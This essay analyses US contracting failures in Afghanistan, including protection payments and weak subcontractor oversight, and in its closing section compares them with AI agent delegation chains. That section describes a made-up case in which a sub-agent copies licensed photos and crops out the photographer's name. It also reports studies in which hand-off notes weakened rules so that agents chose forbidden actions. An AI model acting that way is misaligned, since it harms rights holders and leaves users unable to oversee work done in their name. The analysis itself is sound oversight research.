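The raid also killed many civilians. The military first counted five to seven, according to U.S. Air Forces Central. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Issues New Findings on Controversial Afghan Strike* reports that a second investigation, by Brigadier General Michael Callan, raised the count to 33, including at least 12 children. UPI (2009) reported that the UN, the Afghan government and Afghanistan's human rights commission counted 78 to 92. Human Rights Watch (2009) called Callan's investigation "deeply flawed".

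Callan concluded that some of the men fighting the troops were "most likely" ArmorGroup guards. The uniforms and the badge prove little, since off-duty guards would own both, and armed men might shoot at troops raiding at night without belonging to the Taliban. The mines and the sketches are harder to explain innocently. Accounts differ on what Sadeq wanted from his uncle. One US officer thought he wanted a deal, perhaps a chance to change sides. The sergeant's informants said White II planned to buy him a government post from which he would keep supplying the Taliban.

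Many Afghans and ArmorGroup's staff believed instead that Pink had fed the Americans false information to get rid of a rival. Callan rejected this as "without merit". An Afghan court convicted Pink of giving false information in February 2009 and sentenced him to death, but the verdict did not stand. The weapons and the family tie suggest that he did not invent the whole story. He could still have passed on a true report for his own reasons, and soldiers who knew little about the feud would have had trouble judging his motives.

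ArmorGroup decided it could no longer trust White II's men and dismissed them. ArmorGroup Mine Action kept them, agreed to replace the dead guards with their brothers, and hired a third brother, "Mr. White III". When bombs began to appear on its routes, its country manager worried that White III might be behind them, for money or revenge. The company considered paying White III a monthly bonus if no attack injured its staff. It never paid the bonus, which would have been a protection payment like those truckers made to Ruhullah.

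### The company's reply

ArmorGroup told the BBC that it had engaged workers from two local villages only "upon the recommendation and encouragement of US special forces", according to Sheerin (2010), in *Afghan security firms 'hand in glove' with Taliban*. It added that it had stayed in close contact with them to make sure that it acted in line with US military interests. A spokeswoman for Wackenhut Services, ArmorGroup's parent company, gave the Associated Press (2010) much the same answer. (Wackenhut was speaking about decisions made before it owned the company. Its own parent bought ArmorGroup's parent in May 2008, according to a Wackenhut vice president's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Samuel Brinkley*.)

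The reply is right about Pink and possibly about White. But a recommendation from spring 2007 cannot excuse keeping Pink's men after he murdered White. The claim of close contact is also doubtful. The captain said his dealings with the contractors over local hiring ended once he recommended Pink, and no soldier or Marine who spoke to the Senate Armed Services Committee knew that the mine-clearing company had kept White II's men after Azizabad.

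The mine-clearing company's country manager had a better defense for using local guards. He said that local people would have killed guards from elsewhere who worked outside the base, and that sending them "would have been suicide". His project leader, however, said there were other, more expensive options. The case for local men was weaker still inside the base, where ArmorGroup already had some guards from Kabul. ArmorGroup's team leader would have preferred more of them because they had no local loyalties.

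### Shindand and Highway 1 compared

| | Trucking on Highway 1 | Guards at Shindand |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers below the prime contractor | Typically three: trucking company, Watan, Ruhullah | Two at most: ArmorGroup, then the warlords |
| US forces in sight of the work | No | Yes, at one end of the airfield |
| Control of access | One man, with few exceptions | Two rivals, then mostly one family |
| Who was responsible for looking | A battalion, contracting officers and an oversight directorate, none of them on the road | A contracting officer in Texas and a construction manager in Kabul |

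At Shindand, a shorter chain and nearby troops did not keep the warlords out. Soldiers could see a guard at his post, but not whom he obeyed or who took part of his pay. This hidden information was the main problem, and it is hard to discover by watching people work. ArmorGroup's and ECC's managers had most of it and wrote much of it down. Unlike the HNT prime contractors that did not know they relied on Ruhullah, ECC explicitly told the Air Force about its warlords, but the office that received the information thought its job was to oversee construction.

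Having two suppliers did not help either. White and Pink each had a real competitor, unlike Ruhullah, but they used guns to compete, and each had armed supporters inside the base.

Distance on the road therefore can't be the whole explanation, though roads still mattered. EOD Technology's deputy country manager said that all his supplies came from Herat through territory controlled by "General" Wahab, one of the company's suppliers of guards. Turning Wahab down would have made the trip more dangerous.

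It is hard to say how common such arrangements were, because the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed more than 125 security contracts but examined only two cases at length. Twelve Republican senators, including John McCain, accepted that these cases showed real risks but objected to generalizing from them. They pointed out that the US had at most 26,000 troops in Afghanistan in those years, and that local men with guard jobs had less reason to join the insurgents. That is a fair defense of hiring Afghan guards, but asking ArmorGroup about the men it had fired six days earlier would not have required more troops.

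## The replacement contract and the law against paying the enemy

In June 2010 the House staff advised the Defense Department to contract directly with the companies guarding its convoys, require transparency about subcontractors in its trucking contracts, and inspect the trucking on the road. The department adopted the advice about subcontractors, at least on paper. It planned its new inspections at the gates of its bases rather than on the road, and it did not contract directly with the guard companies.

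In September 2010 General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, also issued contracting guidance to American officers. He warned that spending large sums quickly, with too little oversight, would probably "finance insurgent organizations" unintentionally. At a September 2011 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Congressman John Tierney read this passage aloud and credited the guidance with bringing contracting and operations closer together. Closer coordination was sensible because in 2009 the officers who ran HNT missions and those who ran the contract had each left the problem of the payments to the other. But the guidance did not bind trucking brokers. It also told officers to favor Afghan companies, according to SIGAR's audit *Contracting with the Enemy* (April 2013), and the small Afghan firms were the hardest to check.

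### National Afghan Trucking

The Army awarded the replacement for HNT, called National Afghan Trucking (NAT), in August 2011. Work began on September 16, the day after the hearing. It was potentially worth nearly $1 billion. Kim Denver of the Army and Gary Motsek of the Pentagon described the main terms:

- 20 prime contractors instead of eight, with the work divided into groups so that smaller and local companies could compete
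- vetting before the award, and information about every subcontractor, including its past performance
- a daily count of the trucks actually available
- rates that depended on how much security a trip needed
- random checks at the gates where convoys set out and arrived
- no pay for a failed mission, and a percentage off the month's invoice for theft
- payment in Afghan currency, so that fewer dollars left the country

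Some of these terms dealt with specific failures of HNT. A daily count could show when several prime contractors were relying on the same trucks, if it recorded license plates and not just totals. The new rates also let companies charge openly for a dangerous route, which the department had refused to let one company do in 2009.

Jason Chaffetz doubted that more prime contractors would help. He said that six of the eight HNT primes had committed some kind of fraud, such as false paperwork or excessive profiteering, and that the Army had already lost track of too many companies. Denver replied that 11 of the companies in the new contract had worked under HNT, as prime contractors or subcontractors, and that investigators had not implicated any of them. If both men were right, only the two primes that had not committed fraud could be among the 11, so at least nine must have been subcontractors.

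Making subcontractors into prime contractors may have been the most useful change in NAT, because the Army can make demands directly of a company that has signed a contract with it. Denver put more weight on competition, but competition would not have lowered Ruhullah's price.

Plenty of subcontracting remained. Motsek said that a winning company might own 150 trucks and hire another 450, mostly from owner-drivers, and that American trucking worked the same way. At that rate, the prime contractor would own a quarter of the trucks. Denver would not promise that the new contract was free of companies with a history of fraud. The Army could exclude a suspended company, but not one that was only under investigation.

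The witnesses spoke before the first NAT mission, so they could describe the contract's terms but not its results. The best later evidence is indirect. In April 2013, a year and a half into NAT, SIGAR found that contracting officials could not see most of the subcontracts awarded in Afghanistan. The audit covered the command that had awarded NAT, but it was not about trucking, and NAT may have been better than average.

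### What inspectors could see at the gate

NAT provided for random inspections, which HNT had lacked. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks contractors' work for the Pentagon, would examine the cargo, the condition of the trucks, and the guards' badges and licenses. The Army also sealed trucks that carried sensitive or easily stolen goods and treated a broken seal as a failed mission.

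These are good defenses against theft, because an inspector can see a broken seal or a missing box. They don't reveal payments for safe passage, because a driver who has paid arrives with his seal intact. Under HNT, the guards had also met the trucks miles from the bases, so unless NAT changed that, an inspector at Bagram would have found no guards whose badges he could check.

Tierney asked the witnesses whether anyone was going outside the gates to observe the convoys or whether the Army was still relying on reports. Brigadier General Stephen Townsend answered that Americans did not observe or escort every convoy but covered "significantly more" than a year before, though he gave no number. He also described billboards his soldiers had put up beside some checkpoints to tell drivers that no toll was due. He added that fewer than 30 percent of Afghans could read, and Tierney pointed out that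 the toll collectors were armed.

The Army did escort some cargo. Motsek said that privately guarded convoys could not carry ammunition, weapons, night-vision goggles or loaded computers, and Townsend said that ammunition typically moved with an American escort. The House staff had listed ammunition among HNT's cargo, so either the practice had changed or there were exceptions. The Army was willing to risk soldiers when losing the cargo would be serious enough, but escorting every load of food and fuel would have put far more of them at risk. Congressman Stephen Lynch, one of HNT's harshest critics, thought that the number of American deaths would be "totally unacceptable".

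### A fine smaller than the theft

Tierney told the hearing that a contractor paid a $25,000 penalty for failing to deliver a load of fuel worth more than $40,000. At those figures, a contractor who stole the fuel would profit even if the Army caught him every time.

For the fine to remove the profit, it must satisfy

fine ≥ value of the load ÷ chance of getting caught.

If the Army caught every theft, the fine would have to be $40,000. If it caught half, the fine would have to be $80,000.

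Fixing the fine in dollars was also a mistake, because the price of fuel changes. The trucks on Tierney's list of fuel losses lost an average of about 4,900 gallons each. A $25,000 fine equals the value of that much fuel at about $5.10 a gallon, and at any higher price the stolen fuel is worth more than the fine. Tierney's figure for the fuel's street value works out to about $8 a gallon. A fine of, say, three times the local value of the missing fuel would have risen with the price.

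NAT also withheld the payment for the trip, but that might not have been enough to deter theft. One HNT subcontractor got $14,500 for a trip to the south. If NAT paid about the same, a thief who sold $40,000 of fuel would still be $500 ahead after losing that payment and paying the fine. The deduction from the monthly invoice might have turned that gain into a loss. Townsend said that theft on the roads was about 1 percent overall but as high as 15 percent for fuel, and that the head of Task Force 2010 was working on a better penalty.

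The Army could fine only the prime contractor, but the person who sold the fuel might be a driver two or three tiers below. The fine would deter the driver only if each company in between could collect it from the next. A prime contractor that could not collect might treat fines as a cost and bid higher.

Raising the fine could have encouraged protection payments. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company without a warlord's protection loses one truck in 20 to attacks, and that the Army fines it for those losses too. With a $25,000 fine, the expected cost is $1,250 a truck, which is less than the $1,500 that Commander Ruhullah charged on Highway 1. With an $80,000 fine, it is $4,000, so paying Ruhullah is cheaper. To avoid this problem, the Army would have had to treat attacks differently from theft, which would have required knowing what happened on the road.

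### Who would guard the convoys

The terms Denver described did not give the Army its own contract with the guards. A direct contract would have put the guards in the first tier, where the Army could demand their names and dismiss them. It would also have forced an American official to decide whether to hire Ruhullah. Under HNT, a trucking company had made that decision instead.

The military preferred to wait for an Afghan state force. President Karzai had issued Decree 62 against private security companies, and his government was building the Afghan Public Protection Force to replace them. Townsend agreed with Tierney that American troops had other work and that Afghan forces were not yet ready. He said private companies would keep guarding the convoys for now. Tierney said this left the Army with "the same people" who had caused the investigation.

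A state force would have simplified the chain, since the Army could have dealt with one government instead of dozens of commanders, but it might not have stopped the payments. Afghan policemen were already taking money from the convoys, and Task Force 2010 had traced some of it to insurgents. A state force could also hire a warlord's men. And if no one else could legally provide guards, truckers would have little choice but to pay when its officers asked for extra money.

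### How Section 841 worked

The Army's older tool against a bad company was debarment. Motsek told the hearing that, after Task Force 2010's work, the government had debarred 78 people and companies, suspended another 42 and referred 111 more for a decision. But debarment was slow, and its targets could contest it, as Ruhullah and Watan did.

Motsek asked Congress for two new powers. He wanted the department to be able to look into the affairs of subcontractors, and he wanted commanders to be able to remove a company on the basis of intelligence, with less legal proof. Congress granted both in the defense act for 2012. Section 842 covered subcontractors' records, and Section 841 covered removal. SIGAR described how a case under Section 841 proceeded:

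1. Task Force 2010 chose a target, usually from its own investigations or from vetting reports.
2. It assembled the evidence and did a preliminary intelligence and legal analysis.
3. Several offices in the international forces' joint command reviewed the file.
4. The general in charge of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US military operations in the Middle East and Southwest Asia, decided whether the company was actively supporting the enemy.
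5. CENTCOM e-mailed an unclassified letter naming the company and its associates to the main agencies and to some "heads of contracting activities", the officials who lead the organizations that award contracts.
6. Each of those officials looked for contracts with the company and could bar it from new ones, terminate existing ones or declare them void.
7. The official reported back to CENTCOM.

The government still could not cancel a subcontract itself, because of privity of contract. To address this, the law covered any contract that funded a named company "directly or indirectly". Prime contractors also had to take reasonable care that none of their money reached such a company. Those that didn't could lose their own contracts, so they had a strong reason to end the subcontract.

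In principle this worked at any tier, but it was weaker further down. A prime contractor has no contract with a third-tier company either. It would have to press its own subcontractor to press the next company, and someone in that chain might be a cousin of the named company's owner.

### The first year

By January 18, 2013, CENTCOM had sent four letters naming five companies and their associates. One letter named Kam Air, an Afghan airline. CENTCOM suspended that letter on February 9 so that the Afghan government could investigate.

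The law mainly affected subcontracts. On instructions from the Army Corps of Engineers and an Air Force engineering center, a prime contractor ended eight subcontracts with one named company. They were worth about $12 million, of which the prime contractor had already paid about $5 million. No company lost a prime contract, because none of the named companies held one at the time. The Corps had earlier awarded at least seven contracts, worth over $35 million, to companies or people on the list, but those were no longer active.

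This succeeded in keeping $7 million from a company that the military believed was helping the enemy. But the prime contractor could end these subcontracts because it had signed them, so the company was presumably in the first tier. On Highway 1, Ruhullah was typically two tiers further down.

The evidence against the subcontractor was classified, so the prime contractor could not explain why it was ending the work, and the subcontractor complained to the Afghan government. When the Air Force center asked CENTCOM what to do, CENTCOM advised it to consult a lawyer. The center also had to pay extra for a replacement. A prime contractor that expected the same trouble might not look very hard for named companies among its subcontractors.

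Many officials and contractors did not have the names. The Corps did not receive CENTCOM's first letter, dated July 24, 2012, until the second went out on September 20. Some prime contractors never received the letters, and only contracting officers could see the names in the military's database. CENTCOM began to publish the names on its website in January 2013, but nobody was required to check them.

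The contracts often lacked the clause used to inform companies of the law. SIGAR looked at 101 contracts that CENTCOM's regional contracting centers had signed after the law passed, and 31 lacked the clause. Only 5 of another 101 contracts, from the Corps and the Air Force center, lacked its full text, so the omissions were avoidable.

Section 841 applied only to contracts worth more than $100,000. CENTCOM's contracting command awarded 9,733 contracts in the 2012 fiscal year, and 7,730 of them, or about 80 percent, were below that threshold. But more than half of the $1.7 billion total was in contracts that the law covered, because even if each small contract had been worth the full $100,000, together they would have come to $773 million, or 45 percent. A contract like NAT was far above the threshold. Still, a named company had many small contracts through which it could keep earning American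 money.

The law also applied only to the Defense Department. A second SIGAR audit titled *Contracting with the Enemy*, published in July 2013, looked at the State Department and USAID, the US foreign aid agency. In the 2012 fiscal year, these two agencies awarded about $3 billion in contracts in Afghanistan, often to the same companies as the Defense Department. If one of those companies turned out to be on CENTCOM's list, the agency would have had to end the contract "for convenience", the ordinary procedure for a contractor that has done nothing wrong, and would probably have owed the company as much as the full price.

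### Vetting, and where it stopped

Vetting is meant to catch such companies before they get any money. USAID collected a bidder's business license, bank accounts, citizenship and tribal affiliations, and its security office in Washington checked them against several databases through the government's Terrorist Screening Center. In January 2013, USAID lowered the threshold for vetting from contracts above $150,000 to those above $25,000. SIGAR reported that by June 2013 USAID had reviewed 1,639 requests and rejected 30, less than 2 percent. The State Department had vetted 219 people and cleared all but two.

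Such low rates could mean that few companies with enemy ties applied, perhaps because they expected to fail, or that those companies put forward someone respectable. A check on Watan's officers, for example, would have covered the Popal brothers but not Ruhullah, though it should have found the brothers' old heroin convictions. Names were also an unreliable way to identify people, and there was confusion over how to spell Ruhullah's. Denver told the 2011 hearing that Afghanistan had no universal form of identification, so the military was turning to biometric data such as fingerprints, which were reliable but slow.

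None of this helps with a person whom nobody submits for vetting. USAID vetted prime contractors and first-tier subcontractors. SIGAR's *Contracting with the Enemy* (2022), which returned to the subject nine years later, reports that CENTCOM's vetting in Afghanistan covered the same two levels. Denver had said that NAT would provide for vetting all subcontractors, but CENTCOM either never extended its own checks that far or later stopped doing so.

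### From the 2012 law to 2033

Congress rewrote the law several times. The defense act for 2014 lowered the threshold to $50,000 and extended the law to six other combatant commands, the regional or specialized headquarters that direct US forces. It also let a commander identify a company that had failed to take care where its money went, even if the company had not knowingly paid the enemy. *Prohibition on Contracting with the Enemy*, on the federal contracting website Wifcon, reproduces the act's text.

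The act for 2015 replaced the earlier provisions with a set called "Never Contract with the Enemy". Wifcon's *Prohibition on Providing Funds to the Enemy* shows that the new provisions counted goods and services as funds, so handing over fuel was treated the same as handing over cash. They also gave the government the right to examine any subcontractor's records to check that nothing was going to the enemy. Prime contractors had to include that right in every subcontract above $50,000, and the Pentagon later told them to do the same with the ban on funding the enemy.

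Trucking subcontracts could easily fall below that threshold. If a broker hired a driver one trip at a time, at $14,500 a trip, the driver would never have a subcontract large enough for the clause to apply. Ruhullah's escort for a 300-truck convoy could cost $450,000, well above the threshold, but that would matter only if somebody wrote it down as one subcontract.

The 2015 law was originally set to expire at the end of 2019. Congress extended it to 2021, as Wifcon's *Extension of Prohibition on Providing Funds to the Enemy* shows, and then to 2023. The Senate also wanted to widen the law in the second extension, but the final bill changed only the date, according to Wifcon's *Extension of Never Contract With the Enemy*.

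The defense act for 2024 made the changes the Senate wanted. The relevant section, reproduced in Wifcon's *Extension and Revisions to Never Contract with the Enemy*, removed the $50,000 threshold and moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2033. It renamed the program "threat mitigation in commercial support to operations" and expanded the grounds on which commanders can act against a company outside the United States to include foreign spying, criminal activities and anything else that poses even an indirect risk to American or partner forces. The 2012 law required someone to conclude that Ruhullah was supporting the insurgency, but running a protection racket would probably be enough under the new wording.

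The 2024 act also made the power slower to use. An official must first establish that no milder measure is reasonably available, then give the company 30 days' notice, during which it can ask for a review. These steps are fairer to companies like the subcontractor that lost $7 million of work without an explanation, though the government can still withhold its reasons on security grounds. But if the suspicion is correct, a company could use the 30 days to collect another month's payments and move its trucks to a cousin's firm with a different name. The act also allows the Pentagon to examine records only after a contracting officer makes a written determination based on a finding by the commander.

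### A list without the names

The 2015 law relied heavily on an exclusions list in the System for Award Management, the government's database of contractors, where the Pentagon placed the companies it had restricted. From November 2019, the Pentagon required prime contractors to check the list before hiring a subcontractor and at least once a month afterward.

SIGAR found that the Pentagon had last updated this part of the list on March 3, 2015. CENTCOM sent at least five more letters between December 2016 and June 2020, but none of the names in them appeared there. A prime contractor that followed the rule from the start would have checked the list more than two dozen times before the Pentagon added six names in March 2022, without finding any of the names from those letters.

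The Pentagon explained that CENTCOM's letter was not enough to put a company on the list, because a head of contracting first had to decide to restrict the company. That is a reasonable safeguard, but contracting officials told SIGAR that they did not recall getting any of the letters, which would have told them which companies to consider.

SIGAR also sampled 88 prime contracts from 4,824 that the department had signed for work in Afghanistan between October 2014 and June 2020. None had gone to a named company. This is somewhat reassuring about prime contractors, but if about 160 of the 4,824 contracts had gone to named companies, a random sample of 88 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. The sample did not cover subcontractors, where the eight cases of 2012 had turned up.

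Of the 88 contracts, 18 lacked the clause banning payments to the enemy and 20 lacked the clause on records. Officials and several prime contractors knew of no routine examination of anyone's records. A Pentagon official said that contracting officers generally assumed contractors were taking the necessary care and stepped in only when there was a problem. The military now had the right to examine a subcontractor's records, which it had lacked in the Tamimi case in Iraq, but apparently made little use of it.

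By 2022 the department had carried out five of SIGAR's seven recommendations from 2013. It had not required prime contractors to certify that they had no subcontracts with named companies, arguing that a 1996 law prohibited new certifications. SIGAR replied that the same law allowed them with the agency head's written approval, and that the department had given no substantive reason for refusing. SIGAR had the better legal argument, but a certification might not have achieved much, because a prime contractor that had never heard of its third-tier guards could sign one honestly.

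### Suing the contractors

Families of Americans who died in Afghanistan sued a group of contractors in federal court in Washington on December 27, 2019, according to Law360's *Cabrera et al v. Black & Veatch Special Projects Corporation et al* (2019). They accused the companies of making protection payments that helped fund Taliban attacks. OffshoreAlert's *August Carbera et al v. Black & Veatch Special Projects Corporation* lists Environmental Chemical Corporation, the prime contractor at Shindand air base, among the defendants.

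The families relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets American victims of terrorism sue those who helped the attackers. Plaintiffs need no contract with the company they sue, so they can sue a company at any tier if they can show that it took part. In practice, they are likely to sue large Western firms, which have money and a presence in the United States.

Eight of the companies asked the judge in April 2020 to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims did not fit the law on terrorism. DAI, a large development contractor, also argued that its projects had served American foreign policy (Igoe, 2020, *Aid contractors not liable for US foreign policy*). Watan had tried a similar argument, but supporting a war's aims is different from having permission to pay the other side.

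Two 2026 rulings in other cases bear on the argument. In January, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2026), ruled on a suit against drug and medical device makers over attacks in Iraq. The victims said the companies had bribed a militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, through contracts with a ministry it controlled. The court let the case proceed because the victims had plausibly alleged that the companies' part was "conscious, voluntary, and culpable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Drugmakers Must Face Claims They Aided Iraqi Terrorist Group* (2026). The court considered, among other allegations, that the companies' staff could read about the militia in mainstream newspapers and that the companies kept renewing the contracts.

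This decision binds the court where the Cabrera families sued, and parts of it would help them. A contractor that paid for safe passage after The Nation's article of November 2009 would struggle to claim it didn't know where the money might go. But in the Iraq case the militia allegedly ran the ministry that was the companies' customer, while a prime contractor in Afghanistan might be three companies away from the man who paid the Taliban. A prime contractor that never asked its subcontractors about security could plausibly deny that its part was "conscious", so the law may give a cautious company a reason not to ask.

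In April the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a soldier wounded in a suicide bombing in Afghanistan. The bomber worked under a contract held by Fluor, an American company. According to Whitehurst's *Supreme Court revives wounded veteran's lawsuit against a contractor over suicide bombing*, the majority held that contractors are protected when they carry out the government's instructions, but that Fluor had allegedly failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, partly because the government itself had told contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The case was not about protection payments, but the majority's reasoning would make it harder for a company to cite the war effort in defense of a payment that its contract prohibited.

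Such suits continue. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026) lists one filed in 2025 against the telecommunications company Ericsson, in which victims of attacks in Europe and Afghanistan also allege protection payments. Because these cases come years after the attacks, they could not stop payments on Highway 1, but they can compensate families and may deter companies in the next war.

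### Would any of this have caught Ruhullah?

To reach Ruhullah, a measure usually had to work down to the third tier.

| Measure | Lowest tier it covered on paper | Lowest tier it is known to have reached |
|---|---|---|
| NAT's fines and deductions | Prime contractor | Prime contractor |
| Vetting by CENTCOM and USAID | First | First |
| NAT's disclosure of subcontractors | All | Unknown |
| Section 841 and its successors | All | First, in the eight subcontracts of 2012 |
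| Access to subcontractors' records | All | None routinely, as of 2022 |
| Anti-Terrorism Act suits | All | Unknown |

So no measure is documented to have worked below the first tier. Section 841 had the best chance, because it did not depend on the prime contractor to find the culprit. Task Force 2010 could follow the money up from Ruhullah instead of down from the Army, and the task force's documents listed him as a recipient of HNT money. The prime contractors would then have had a name to look for, although they would have needed to know that Watan's guards were his.

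A simpler method had worked with the Afghan police. Motsek mentioned that the international community had begun to pay some policemen through their cell phones, so that their commanders could not take a share. The Army could have tried this with truck drivers and guards. Their employers would have had to hand over a list of everyone who worked on each convoy, which the Army had lacked since 2009. A warlord could still have collected money from the guards afterward, but only a few dollars at a time.

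Catching Ruhullah would also have left the Army without his guards. The Afghan authorities faced that problem when they banned Watan in May 2010, and they let it return within two weeks. An American official with the power to void Ruhullah's contracts would have faced the same choice, and the law provided no other way to get the trucks to Kandahar.

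## AI agents that delegate to sub-agents: what the person in charge can see

The Army learned about its convoys mostly from reports that originated with the trucking brokers. Someone who gives a large task to an AI agent can end up in much the same position. The agent that receives the task, called the lead agent, may hand parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents, which may hand on parts of their share. The sequence of hand-offs from the person to the agent that does the work is called a delegation chain. When the work is done, the person usually sees a result and the lead agent's summary.

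### Briefs and reports

A language model works from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the pages it has opened and the output of its tools. Contexts have a limited size, and a long search fills them with material that is useless afterward. Sub-agents are a way around this. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a system for online research, finding one fact can take many steps without much judgment, so a sub-agent may as well take those steps in a context of its own. A search goes like this:

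1. The lead agent splits the question into parts and writes a brief for each.
2. A sub-agent starts work from its brief in a separate context.
3. It searches and reads, often over many steps.
4. It sends back a short report.
5. The lead agent compares the reports and decides what is still missing.

The lead agent can't observe step 3. It also has to write good briefs, because sub-agents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or look up facts the lead agent had already confirmed.

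SearchSwarm's sub-agents cannot delegate, so its chains stop at one level. Other systems allow longer chains. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes an agent that receives the brief "Build the search feature" and splits it among three sub-agents of its own. Osmani writes that "the parent never sees those details," which he means as an advantage. Similarly, a vice president of engineering does not assign tasks to individual engineers, and a lead agent that followed every detail would soon fill its context again.

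Some newer tools are less strictly layered. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that lets a lead agent delegate to several teammates working in parallel. These teammates share a task list and can message each other, which ordinary sub-agents can't do. This helps them coordinate, but it gives the person in charge more messages to follow.

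### What a hand-off can lose

A lead agent's brief to a sub-agent may leave out the user's constraints. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on whether delegation makes models less safe, distinguishes between a lead agent keeping a request to itself, forwarding it unchanged, and forwarding a version that omits context or rewords the purpose. In the last case, the sub-agent sees only the altered version, so it cannot tell that anything is missing.

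Users leave some constraints out of their requests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person would take to include limits on size, price and delivery time. A lead agent has to infer those limits and write them down. If it just copies the user's words, each later agent has to make the same guess with less information about the user.

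A sub-agent may not report how it did the work. Delegation is meant to produce a short report, so the sub-agent has to cut most of the detail, which may include a failed search, a doubt about a source or a shortcut it took.

The third loss concerns authority, because sub-agents often act through the user's accounts and passwords. A shop that receives an order from a company's account can't tell whether a manager approved it or a sub-agent three hand-offs away decided to place it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that no sub-agent should receive more authority than the agent that delegated to it. This limit is sensible, but the shop would still see only the account, much as the Americans saw Watan's license and not Ruhullah.

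### Agents from different companies

When one company runs the whole chain, it can in principle look inside every agent. It no longer can when one of its agents delegates work to another company's agent, which the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard makes possible. Google published the standard in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and that more than 150 organizations support it. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees other agent standards.

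A company that offers an agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills and explains how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent normally creates a task with an ID, and the calling agent can track the task's status, for example from "submitted" to "working" to "completed". The calling agent then collects the output, but it does not learn which model, tools, memory or plan the remote agent used.

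This opacity is deliberate. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Companies would be reluctant to use the protocol if their agents had to reveal how they worked, and the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that the principle protects their intellectual property. A remote agent may reveal some of its reasoning but doesn't have to.

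A remote agent can pause a task to ask for more information or another password. The other statuses mostly show how far the work has got. Version 1.0 of the specification has nine statuses, four of which are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. None of them shows whether the agent broke a rule along the way, just as a truck's arrival at the gate doesn't show how it got there. In an early version of the specification, the task record also had no dedicated field for listing any further agents the remote agent had used, although a company could add them under "metadata".

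The agent card is the company's own description of its agent, just as Watan's website was the company's own description of itself. Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests on a card are closer to advertising copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

### Forty photographs of birds

Suppose that an editor at a small publisher asks an agent for 40 photographs of alpine birds for a field guide. The publisher needs the right to print them, and they may cost no more than $2,000 in total. In this made-up example, the task goes through three hand-offs:

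| Hand-off | What the brief asks for | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent to first-tier sub-agent | 40 photographs with print rights, for at most $2,000 | 40 photographs, $1,840 |
| First tier to second tier | 10 of the photographs, "suitable for a book", for at most $500 | 10 photographs, $500 |
| Second tier to third tier, another company's agent | Sharp photographs of a wallcreeper and a ptarmigan, for at most $40 | "Completed", 2 photographs, $40 |

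The first brief contains both of the editor's conditions. In the second, "with print rights" has become "suitable for a book", which could just mean high resolution. The second-tier sub-agent buys eight licensed photographs for $460. It has $40 left and still needs pictures of two rare birds, so it uses Agent2Agent to hire a photo-finding agent. This third brief has no condition about rights. The third-tier agent copies both pictures from a photographer's website, where a print license costs $150. It crops out the photographer's name and charges $40.

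The editor receives 40 sharp photographs of the right birds, under budget. The editor would not find the problem by looking at the pictures and adding up the bills. The $40 looks like an ordinary purchase, just as HNT's trucking companies could hide protection payments in their price per truck. The only sign of the problem is the two missing licenses, which nobody further down the chain knew to ask for.

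This could happen without any of the publisher's own agents lying. The first-tier sub-agent reworded a condition, and the second-tier one followed the brief it had. The company at the bottom had a motive to cut corners, but its agent never received the condition it broke. The budget figure stayed the same through all three hand-offs, probably because each agent needed it to do its work. A condition about rights is easier to drop because the pictures look the same without it.

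A small loss at each step adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every hand-off passes on a constraint intact 95 percent of the time, and that the hand-offs are independent. The chance that the constraint survives is then

0.95³ ≈ 86 percent after three hand-offs, and

0.95⁴ ≈ 81 percent after four.

If the lead agent could also misread the editor, there would be four hand-offs to count. With five constraints instead of one, each with an independent 95 percent chance of surviving each hand-off, the chance that all five survive four hand-offs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

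Real hand-offs are unlikely to be independent. Sub-agents that run on the same model may tend to drop the same kinds of condition, so some conditions would be lost often and others very rarely. A later agent might also guess a missing condition correctly. The calculation shows how quickly small losses can build up, but the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

### Measured losses on the way down

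*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build other AI agents. In the system it examined, a lead agent delegated the programming to a sub-agent through two text fields, "task" and "context". Each call started a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remained. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the lead agent had a detail that the sub-agent needed but did not pass it on. This is a lower bound, because a detail that arrived only after the sub-agent had written the code was counted as the sub-agent's mistake.

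If that were the loss rate per hand-off, a detail would survive four hand-offs about 66 percent of the time. But one build can involve several calls, and the name of a data field may get lost less often than a legal condition.

Most of these losses occurred in builds of compliance-review tools, where affected builds scored an average of 0.18 and the rest 0.44. In one case, the lead agent left out the name of the field that held the contract under review. The sub-agent's code tried three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to check.

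Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied rules directly. In each of 1,296 trials, a model read an office request and correctly spotted a condition that blocked it, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. Another call to a model produced a hand-off note. A third chose what to do from the note, without access to the full policy. The researchers varied the kind of note:

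| Hand-off note | Rule weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement of the rule | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Left the approval for someone further down to settle | 76.7 percent | 60.8 percent |
| Summary after several simulated hand-offs | 97.2 percent | 31.9 percent |

The rule did not always disappear. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tried to send the document. Roughly the same thing happened to "with print rights" in the editor's chain.

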